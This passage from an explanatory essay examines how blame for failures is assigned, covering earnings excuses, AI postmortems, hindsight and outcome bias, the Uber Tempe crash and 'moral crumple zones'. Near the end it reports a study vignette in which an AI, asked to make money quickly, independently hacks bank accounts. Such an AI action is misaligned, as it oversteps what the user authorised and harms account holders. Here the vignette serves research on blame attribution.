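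The odds ratio also depends on how the researcher sorts the explanations. Six of the 28 external explanations for failures might concern contractors that the company had hired. If the researcher counts those as internal, there are 18 internal and 22 external explanations for failures, and the odds ratio falls from 13 to about 7.

Even a precise odds ratio of 13 would not prove bias, because successes and failures can have different causes. A careful developer tests its model before release and fixes the faults it finds, so the remaining failures tend to come from things it couldn't test, such as customers' settings or other companies' software. Better testing therefore increases the share of failures that have an outside cause, and a good developer could have a high odds ratio because it reports causes accurately.

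The researcher therefore needs an outside standard. If independent investigators examined the same 80 events and found internal causes for 30 of the 40 successes and 24 of the 40 failures, their odds ratio would be (30/10) / (24/16) = 2. The company's ratio of 13 would be more than six times as high, which would be much better evidence of bias than the 13 alone.

The comparison can also expose bias when there is no asymmetry. For example, a company might name internal causes for 20 of its 40 successes and 20 of its 40 failures. Its odds ratio is 1, which looks fair, but if investigators trace 30 of the failures to the company's own decisions, the company has wrongly blamed outside causes for at least ten of them.

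A further problem with AI postmortems is that companies write them only about failures. To study how companies explain their successes, a researcher would have to use launch announcements or benchmark reports, which different people write for different readers. Some of the difference between the explanations would then come from comparing marketing with engineering.

### Whether an excuse is plausible

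Independent investigators rarely examine why a company missed its profit forecast, so accounting researchers have used indirect evidence to judge the company's explanation. In *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, Kimbrough and Wang (2014) checked how many other companies in the same industry also had bad news that quarter, and how closely the company's earnings usually moved with those of its industry and the market. Blaming the economy is less plausible if the company's competitors are doing well or if its earnings have never followed the economy much.

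They applied these tests to quarterly press releases from 94 companies between 1999 and 2005. According to Accounting Today's *Investors Prove Wise at Judging Self-Serving Earnings Explanations*, 1,023 of the 1,790 quarterly results, or 57%, came with at least one explanation that looked self-serving. Investors' reactions depended heavily on how plausible the explanations were. The figures below show how share prices moved relative to the market over the three days around the announcement, for companies with a typical good or bad surprise.

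| | Most plausible explanation | Least plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better results than expected, credited to the company | +4.77% | −0.79% |
| Worse results than expected, blamed on outside causes | −1.42% | −5.11% |

Share prices reflect investors' beliefs, which can be wrong, but Kimbrough and Wang also looked at later earnings. Investors' judgements agreed with how long the good or bad surprises lasted. Some of the explanations that looked self-serving therefore contained real information, and anyone who dismissed them all would have made worse predictions.

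Companies were more likely to give implausible explanations if they were large, if many analysts followed them, or if insiders were likely to be trading their shares around the announcement. Accounting Today reports that Kimbrough and Wang take this as a sign of opportunism, since managers at these companies have more to gain from propping up the share price. This pattern is some of the better evidence for a motive, though large companies also differ from small ones in many other ways.

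Emory University (2004) described an experiment in which people read about a company that blamed bad results on an earthquake. Everyone saw the same results and explanation, but some read that the earthquake had struck close to the company's stores and others that it had struck far away. Readers made less pessimistic forecasts when the earthquake was close. The researchers warned that a self-serving explanation can backfire if it isn't plausible.

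An excuse can cite a fact and still be wrong about the cause. In *Cutting Through the Spin* (Smith School of Business, 2014), Kimbrough says that many companies blamed missed earnings on the September 11 attacks even when the attacks had played no part in the decline. The shortened note in the triage case could be an excuse of this kind.

A version of the industry test would help there. If the shortened note was to blame, other hospitals that use the same contractor's software should also miss urgent patients with long notes, and hospitals that send complete notes should miss fewer. If both groups miss women with jaw pain equally often, the vendor's excuse looks weak. But no single hospital can make that comparison, and the vendor usually holds the records for all of them.

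An explanation can also be part fact and part excuse. In *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, Gong, Hao and Wang examined how managers blame outside causes when discussing results in annual reports, using a statistical model to split this blame into a credible part and a strategic part. Both parts were larger in companies that were doing badly, which makes sense because a struggling company is likely to have more real outside trouble and more reason to exaggerate it.

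### When companies take the blame

Evidence from annual reports suggests that accepting fault can also be attractive to a company, so an admission of fault isn't necessarily truthful. Salancik and Meindl (1984) studied 18 years of chief executives' explanations and compared companies with stable and unstable performance. The managers of the unstable companies claimed responsibility more often, for bad results as well as good ones, and seemed reluctant to blame outside events. When they did mention such events, they tended to announce changes of executives at the same time, which implied that management was dealing with the trouble.

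Salancik and Meindl argue that these managers had little real control over their results and took the blame to make readers think they had more.

Companies that accept blame may also do better financially. The Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance* describes a study by Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens, in which companies that took responsibility for poor performance in their annual reports had higher share prices a year later. Lee's explanation is that a company that accepts responsibility "appear[s] more in control". Salancik and Meindl likewise found that the companies in their study that accepted blame did better afterwards. Neither result shows that the admission caused the improvement. A company may find it easier to admit a problem it already knows how to fix, and such a company would probably have recovered anyway.

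A review of an AI failure can therefore be self-serving even when it puts the cause inside the company. A vendor that writes "we set the threshold for urgent cases too high" accepts blame for something it can correct in an afternoon. "Our model ignores jaw pain and we do not know why" also accepts blame, but is far more alarming to a hospital. A vendor with both faults could admit to the threshold, seem candid, and leave out the finding that would lose it customers. A researcher using the odds ratio would count that review in the vendor's favour.

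### What researchers have found about AI failures

Much less research deals directly with AI, and its findings differ somewhat from the older pattern. *My Fault, Not AI's Fault* (Du, Lins and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 466 people on how employees explain their results when they use generative AI. Participants held mainly themselves accountable for both successes and failures, but also assigned some accountability to others involved.

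People can hold mainly themselves accountable for both successes and failures and still show a self-serving bias, if they do so less after a failure. In an invented example, people who assigned themselves 80% of the accountability for a success and 55% for a failure would be the main party each time, but the odds ratio would still be above 3. The size of the shift therefore matters as well as who was held most accountable. Accountability also differs slightly from cause. An employee may feel that she should answer for a report because she signed it, while believing that the AI made the mistake.

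Du and colleagues found that users mostly hold themselves accountable, which would still matter for reviews if it held in real workplaces. If the nurse readily agrees that she should have reread the note, the hospital's account will match the vendor's, and the agreement will look like confirmation. But the study covered people who used AI systems, so it doesn't show how the people who build and sell those systems behave.

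The best source so far on developers is the AI Incident Database study by Richards and colleagues, who found only five official statements that a company had volunteered. They started from 163 news reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses. The database defines a response as a public, official statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. About 97% of the tagged reports did not meet that definition, and many recorded how victims, parents or lawmakers had reacted.

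Other accounts quoted what a company had told a journalist or regulator in answer to a private request. Richards and colleagues say that these statements often blamed a user or a third party. For example, a magazine publisher blamed the supplier of articles allegedly written by AI. They don't count how often this happened, so we can't tell whether most of the statements did this or only a memorable few. A journalist following up an accusation also invites a defensive answer, and may print its most defensive line.

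In the five official statements, by contrast, the companies had little room to deny what had happened, according to the study. They said they meant to learn from it, but they didn't say what they had learned or what they would do differently. The main weakness of these voluntary statements was therefore that they explained too little for anyone to judge whether the blame was in the right place, not that they blamed outsiders.

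Incidents were also less likely to have a tagged response when the same company had built and run the system. Such cases made up about 45% of all the incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. These companies might be expected to respond more often, since they have most of the evidence and don't have to wait for anyone else. But the numbers are small, and because the tags include reactions from outsiders, the gap may reflect public controversy as much as companies' willingness to explain themselves.

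Leaving some failures unexplained can distort the record even if every published review is accurate. Suppose a company has 20 failures, ten caused mainly by outside factors and ten mainly by the company itself. It publishes reviews of eight from the first group and two from the second, and identifies the cause correctly each time. Outside factors will then be the main cause in 80% of its reviews but only 50% of its failures. Readers could not detect this by checking the ten published reviews. They would need a list of all 20 failures.

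## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement of a decision

Even an outside investigator with a complete list of failures and nothing to gain would know how each case ended, which the people involved could not have known when they made their decisions. Knowing the outcome helps prevent the next failure, but it can distort a judgement about what someone should have expected beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a doctor who testifies that a colleague should have spotted a tumour on an early X-ray, although only a later X-ray shows it clearly. Anyone judging the colleague should use only the first X-ray, even though doctors planning the patient's treatment should use both.

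### Fischhoff's experiments

Much of the research on hindsight bias builds on *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. He listed four possible outcomes and asked how likely each had been, given the facts in the passage. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that named one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four endings were false.

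| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate after reading that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events, which gave him 24 comparisons like the ones in the table. In all 24, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of those told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

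The ending also changed which facts people thought were important. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read no ending rated this fact 4.28 on average, those who read that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who read that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. The same effect can influence a postmortem's list of missed warning signs, because the writer picks them from the record after learning the outcome.

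These results alone don't prove that anyone made a mistake. Someone who hears that the British won may reasonably conclude that their position was stronger than it looked. Fischhoff therefore told another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. A reviewer who writes that the nurse should have seen the danger makes the same kind of guess about someone else's state of mind.

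### How large and how reliable the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it would. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called this effect small. They calculated that hindsight bias might change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task and what they learn about the outcome, and that in some conditions it might change nobody's.

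Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. A postmortem is much more like a case history, so the average effect of 0.39 may be somewhat too high for postmortems.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. The replication record in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not, although an exploratory analysis of all the comparisons together gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has a similar title and reports its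 main result in almost the same words, so the two may describe the same data. Many other studies support hindsight bias, so it is probably real, but nobody can assume that it has distorted a particular review by a particular amount.

### "I said so", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier prediction ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that events could not have gone any other way ("it had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could personally have predicted the outcome ("I knew it would happen"). Experiments suggest these components are partly separate, though Roese and Vohs describe the evidence as sparse.

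After the missed heart attack, a manager at the hospital might express all three. "I warned them about the contractor's software" is a claim about memory, which reviewers can check against old emails. "With that software, it was only a matter of time" is a claim about inevitability, which they can test by counting how many long notes went through the software without harm. "I could tell that night would go wrong" is a claim about foresight, and it is the hardest to check because people seldom write down what they expect.

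People are more likely to think an outcome was inevitable if they have a clear story about how it came about. A postmortem is supposed to provide such a story, so it can strengthen this hindsight bias. Counterfactuals in the review can also make the bias worse. According to Roese and Vohs, imagining a different ending tends to reduce hindsight bias if people think only about the ending. But if they focus on one prominent act that would have changed the outcome, they gain a satisfying explanation and the bias grows. "Had the nurse reread the note, the patient would have been treated in time" is a counterfactual of this kind.

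In a 2006 experiment by Roese and colleagues, people who watched a computer animation of a traffic accident showed more than twice as much hindsight bias as people who got the same information as text and diagrams. The bias also grows over time. An organisation should therefore ask people soon after a failure what they had expected, even if finding the cause takes weeks.

### Judging a decision by its result

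Hindsight bias affects how likely an outcome seems to have been, while outcome bias affects how good a decision seems. Suppose an engineer at the triage vendor releases an update that, according to careful tests, will miss one urgent patient in 10,000, down from three with the old version. The update then misses a patient, who dies. A reviewer who now thinks the engineer should have expected far more misses is showing hindsight bias. Another reviewer might accept the one-in-10,000 figure and still call the release a bad decision because a patient died, which is outcome bias.

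*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and money gambles, were told how each had turned out, and rated the quality of the thinking or the competence of the person who made the decision. The students gave better ratings when the result was good, even though they thought that results should not count.

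A bad result can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision if the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. For example, suppose that one in five of a company's release decisions is careless, and that careless releases harm someone 10% of the time and careful ones 2% of the time. After a harmful release, the chance that the decision was careless is

0.2 × 0.10 / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 56%

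A reviewer who has read nothing else is right to become more suspicious, since the chance was only 20% before. But if the reviewer has seen everything the engineer saw, they can judge the decision directly, and the death is no further evidence about it. Baron and Hershey's students were in that position, since they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker.

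The first of the five studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the effect again. The original participants judged both good and bad outcomes, so they had a chance to notice that they were being inconsistent. Participants in the replication didn't judge both, and neither does someone reviewing a real incident, which has only one outcome.

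Outcome bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* repeated an experiment in which chance outcomes had affected how ethical people thought a decision was, but its main planned analysis did not confirm the original result.

### Doctors who judged the same care differently

The most useful evidence for postmortems comes from medicine, where professionals review each other's decisions as part of their work. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and injured the patient, either temporarily or permanently. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the severity of the injury, and divided the cases at random into two sets so that each reviewer saw only one version of each. The reviewers were 112 practising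 anaesthetists who did not know the purpose of the study. They could rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The more severe injury led to significantly harsher ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs.

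Both versions of every case ended in harm, so the anaesthetists were not comparing a success with a failure. Reviewers of AI failures could likewise judge the same flawed decision more harshly if it led to a patient's death than if it led to a brief delay. However, the experiment doesn't separate the two biases. Some anaesthetists may have thought the permanent injury was easier to foresee, and others may have judged the care by its result.

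More recent experiments with doctors have found a similar pattern. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners marked trainees' diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25, close to a fail, when the patient did badly. Even so, most of the supervisors' written feedback was about the trainee's process. A postmortem that discusses only process can likewise be harsher because the outcome was bad.

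A bad outcome may have less effect on how people judge very good care. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases. In three of them, participants gave lower ratings when told of a bad outcome than when told of a good outcome or none at all. The outcome made no difference to ratings in the fourth, a headache case that the researchers had written as an example of excellent care. One case is too few to establish a rule, but it suggests that knowing the outcome distorts judgement most when the decision was debatable, as decisions in a contested postmortem usually are.

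Knowing the outcome of a case can bias doctors even when they are looking for bias in another doctor's reasoning. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and mark on a list which cognitive biases had affected the doctor's reasoning. In half of the cases the outcome implied that the diagnosis was right, and in the other half that it was wrong. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

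They also disagreed about which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It ranged from 0.000 to 0.044 for individual biases. When a review blames a failure on the nurse's "confirmation bias", that finding may therefore depend mostly on who wrote the review. The same warning applies to critics who look for self-serving bias in a company's postmortem, since they too know that the product failed.

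### How both errors can appear in one review

How foreseeable a failure looks in hindsight depends partly on who is judging whom, so hindsight may not hurt companies and the people who use their products equally. Roese and Vohs report that several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, while others found more. In one study that found more, supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias after he lost Israel's 1999 election than his opponents did.

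One explanation is that people who felt in control of a situation, as at work, tend to protect their self-esteem by saying they could never have seen the bad outcome coming. Bystanders have nothing to excuse and can look clever by saying they knew it all along.

A vendor that writes a postmortem was an outside observer of the nurse's click, but it was in control when it designed the screen and hired the contractor. It could therefore write that "the nurse should have recognised jaw pain as a warning sign" and, a page later, that "nobody could have anticipated the interaction between the two systems". Both statements favour the vendor, because the first makes the nurse's slip look more obvious than it was and the second makes the vendor's own risk look less obvious. This is an inference from research on individuals who were not writing on behalf of a company.

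The second sentence is even more effective if the vendor also claims that the failure was inevitable. According to another explanation that Roese and Vohs discuss, making sense of a bad outcome can strengthen people's belief that it had to happen, while the wish to protect their self-esteem weakens their belief that they could have known. A company that thinks this way would conclude that the failure was bound to happen, that nobody could have predicted it, and that the company is therefore not to blame.

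Hindsight bias doesn't require self-interest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded from their data that it may come mainly from how people process information rather than from their motives. An outside reviewer with no stake could therefore be just as unfair to the nurse as one with a stake. There is more reason to suspect self-interest when a review applies hindsight to the nurse but not to the vendor.

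Either sentence could also be true, and the way to find out is to ask people who don't know the outcome. The vendor could put the original note among 30 others and ask ten nurses to rate them all. It could ask ten engineers who have not heard of the case to list what might go wrong when one program passes notes to another. If two of the nurses flag the note and seven of the engineers mention long notes, the review has things the wrong way round. If nine nurses flag it and no engineer mentions long notes, the vendor was right on both counts. (Whether hindsight also distorts judgements of what a *model* should have noticed is a separate question, which investigators can explore by replaying the incident.)

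### Which remedies work, and how much bias they leave

Telling people to ignore the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's second experiment, about 85% of the effect remained after the instruction (9.2 points, down from 10.8), and the drop could have been due to chance. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

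In one small trial, an instruction to disregard the outcome reduced students' hindsight bias. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 psychology students and 49 professionals to rate the risk that a man who had killed his mother would reoffend after his release. Some also read that he had later committed a violent offence. Others read this too but were told to disregard it because nobody could have known it at the time. Giving this reason may have helped, since Fischhoff's instruction had not given one. But each group had only 13 to 22 people, so the result is weak evidence against a much longer record of failed warnings.

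The professionals in the trial showed no significant bias, but the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. Evidence on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias is mixed. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, while Guilbault and colleagues found no relation. Roese and Vohs suggest that experience helps where people get clear and frequent feedback on their judgements, as weather forecasters do. Incident reviewers rarely learn whether they were right about what someone could have foreseen, so they have little chance to improve.

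Roese and Vohs recommend a method called "consider the opposite", in which people explain how events could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, clinicians who already knew the correct diagnosis gave a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. This reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. It is better to ask for only two or three alternatives, because in several studies people who had to think of ten found it difficult, took the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, and ended up more biased.

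In the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, however, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not have smaller effects than other studies. This may still be consistent with the trials of "consider the opposite", because the meta-analysis grouped different attempts together and compared separate studies that also differed in other ways. Still, it is a good reason not to expect much from a few extra questions on a postmortem form.

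Hiding the outcome should work better, since reviewers can't be influenced by something they don't know. The emergency-care study supports this. In three of its four cases, doctors who read no ending gave higher ratings than doctors who read a bad one. A commentary published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends that reviewers classify diagnostic mistakes without learning what happened to the patient, and that an independent panel assess the process of care.

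This remedy suits only part of a review. Investigators can't work out why a patient had a heart attack in the waiting room without knowing that it happened, so only the people who judge the decisions can work without the outcome. Even they may guess it, because organisations seldom review a night when all went well. To prevent this, someone would have to mix the record of the failure with records of similar nights that ended safely, and remove anything written after the decision. If reviewers then criticise the nurse's click as often on the safe nights as on the bad one, they are judging the click itself, and their criticism deserves more weight.

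## Blaming the user or the operator

Hiding the outcome from reviewers would remove only one of their reasons for blaming the nurse. She was also the last person who could have caught the assistant's error, and people tend to blame whoever is in that position. An unusually well-documented example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact.

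### How blame reaches the last person in the chain

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 months | Uber stopped putting a second operator in its test cars. |
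| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead. |
| 3.9 seconds | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her. |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a collision was imminent but held back the brakes for one second. |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up. |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer away. |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because its radar might have interfered with Uber's own.

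Anyone who works backwards from the impact comes to Vasquez first. Uber's design contributed to this. Its engineers had programmed the one-second delay partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take control, so an operator who didn't react would fail after the software did.

Her failure was also easier to see than the engineers' decision to switch off a brake. A camera inside the car had filmed her glancing down and then gasping, and television stations repeated the clip.

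A reviewer who only compared everyone's conduct with the written rules would find far more against Vasquez than against the engineers. Uber banned operators from using phones, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video. But Uber broke no federal safety standard by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, because none required cars to have it.

Finally, an operator's mistake is easy to correct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. After the crash, Uber took nine months to return to public roads. By then it had put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that raised an alert when an operator looked away, and changed its radar so that the Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay active.

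In the Uber case, some of the earliest public blame came from the police. About a week after the crash, a newspaper quoted Tempe's police chief as saying that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged. Federal investigators published their first findings about the software two months later.

### What the prosecutors and the safety board concluded

The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and returned the case. The Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the letter recommended that police investigate the driver further, and that Uber declined to comment.

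Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Billeaud and Snow reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Associated Press) that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car, and that a crash had been only a matter of time.

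The NTSB found that Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards the place where she had put her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. But her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If they were right, part of the distraction came from her job. Operators have a stake in the explanation too, though. Vasquez had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, and the tablet's data showed that she was not.

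The NTSB does not assign blame and had no product to defend, but it gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because of her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails, as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

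Several changes might have prevented the death, so the ranking doesn't follow from prevention alone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. Volvo's simulations suggested that its own braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber ran a simulation with software from September 2018 and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and missed her. Uber supplied this result itself, although it reflected badly on the software that had been driving the car.

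The NTSB also made six new recommendations, none of them to safety drivers. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. Although the NTSB included the operator's phone use in its probable cause, most of the recommendations concern how companies plan their tests and who approves them.

Macrae (2022) traced the causes of the crash further in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. According to Richards and colleagues, the study identified 24 sources of risk from public accounts of the crash. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) sorts such risks into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural. The range of causes shows how much a review can miss if it considers only the driver,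 though the length of such a list proves little by itself.

Richards and colleagues note that the crash was unusual because, as a transport accident, it led to detailed public investigations. Most AI incidents are not investigated this way. If the only evidence had been the video of Vasquez and Uber's phone policy, an outsider would have had little reason to suspect any cause other than Vasquez.

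### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. It can happen by accident or by design, so it does not require anyone to be dishonest.

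Elish's main examples are older than modern AI. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

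In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

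Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. She suggests several reasons for this. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers designed it to do. She argues that at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the automation worked as designed and the design was part of the problem.

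The examples are persuasive, but Elish chose them to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. They also involve people who made serious mistakes. She accepts that the pilots should have had the time and knowledge to recover. To call the blame misplaced, one has to show that the operator had less control than the critics assumed, and that others with at least as much control got less blame.

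The second condition clearly holds in the Uber case, since prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. The first is harder to establish. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at a phone or at the car's touchscreen. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal post, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly to such a threat. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds suggests that someone watching the road would not have needed to respond instantly. Vasquez had almost no control over the software, though she had a good deal of control over where she looked. The NTSB did not treat the technology as faultless, so the idea fits the prosecution better than the investigation.

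A company can also create the basis for this kind of blame before anything goes wrong. When Tesla released its Autosteer software in 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, but that they had to keep them there and remained responsible. This was a fair warning about a limited product, but it also meant that after almost any later crash, Tesla could point out that the driver had not followed instructions.

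The NTSB has found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes involving partly automated cars, including a fatal 2016 crash in Florida of a Tesla running on Autopilot. After that investigation, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. The NTSB was treating inattention as something manufacturers should expect and design for, so a company that has only warned its customers has done only part of what the agency asked.

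### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

Earlier experiments provide mixed evidence on whether people automatically blame the nearest human, according to Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). They cite a 2021 study by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado as evidence that people blame automated vehicles more than the humans involved. In another 2021 study, people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a company for the same decision.

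The question matters in court because judgments about legal causation often rest on common sense. Carro and Lagnado mention two American families who sued chatbot companies after their teenage sons became emotionally dependent on Character.AI and ChatGPT and took their own lives. The families blame the chatbots, but Carro and Lagnado note that one could also consider parental oversight and the authorities' duty to protect minors. Someone has to choose among these possible causes before a court can decide who is liable.

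Carro and Lagnado studied how people make this selection in five experiments with participants in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack into bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

People blamed the AI more than Brown, but when Brown explicitly told the AI to break into the accounts, his blame rating was 87 and the AI's was 47. People therefore seem to look for the party that chose the harmful act. They don't always blame the human or whoever acted last.

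However, participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown's average blame was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. The AI that asked for the money scored 26, compared with 50 for Brown in that role.

Two further experiments included more parties to blame. One introduced a developer who had not tested the system properly. The other had no developer but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The table shows average blame when the user had asked only for money.

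| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| User, AI and developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User and a two-part AI | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not mentioned |

Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's blame by about 13 points (p = 0.044) and the AI's by about 5, but the AI's drop was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human affects only how people judge the other humans. The evidence for this is weak, because the two drops did not differ significantly when compared directly. When the user, Brown, had ordered the theft himself, adding the developer didn't reduce his blame at all.

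The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation. Splitting the AI in two added no human to the story, yet it lowered the user's blame even more, by about 21 points. People may simply blame the user less when the story has more parties in it, although nobody asked them to divide a fixed total. If so, a vendor can make an operator look worse by describing an accident as involving only one person and one machine.

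The version with the developer is also a fairly demanding test of the moral crumple zone. Brown left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, and the developer argued that users were supposed to watch it continuously, much as a company might argue about a careless safety driver. Participants still blamed the developer most and Brown least.

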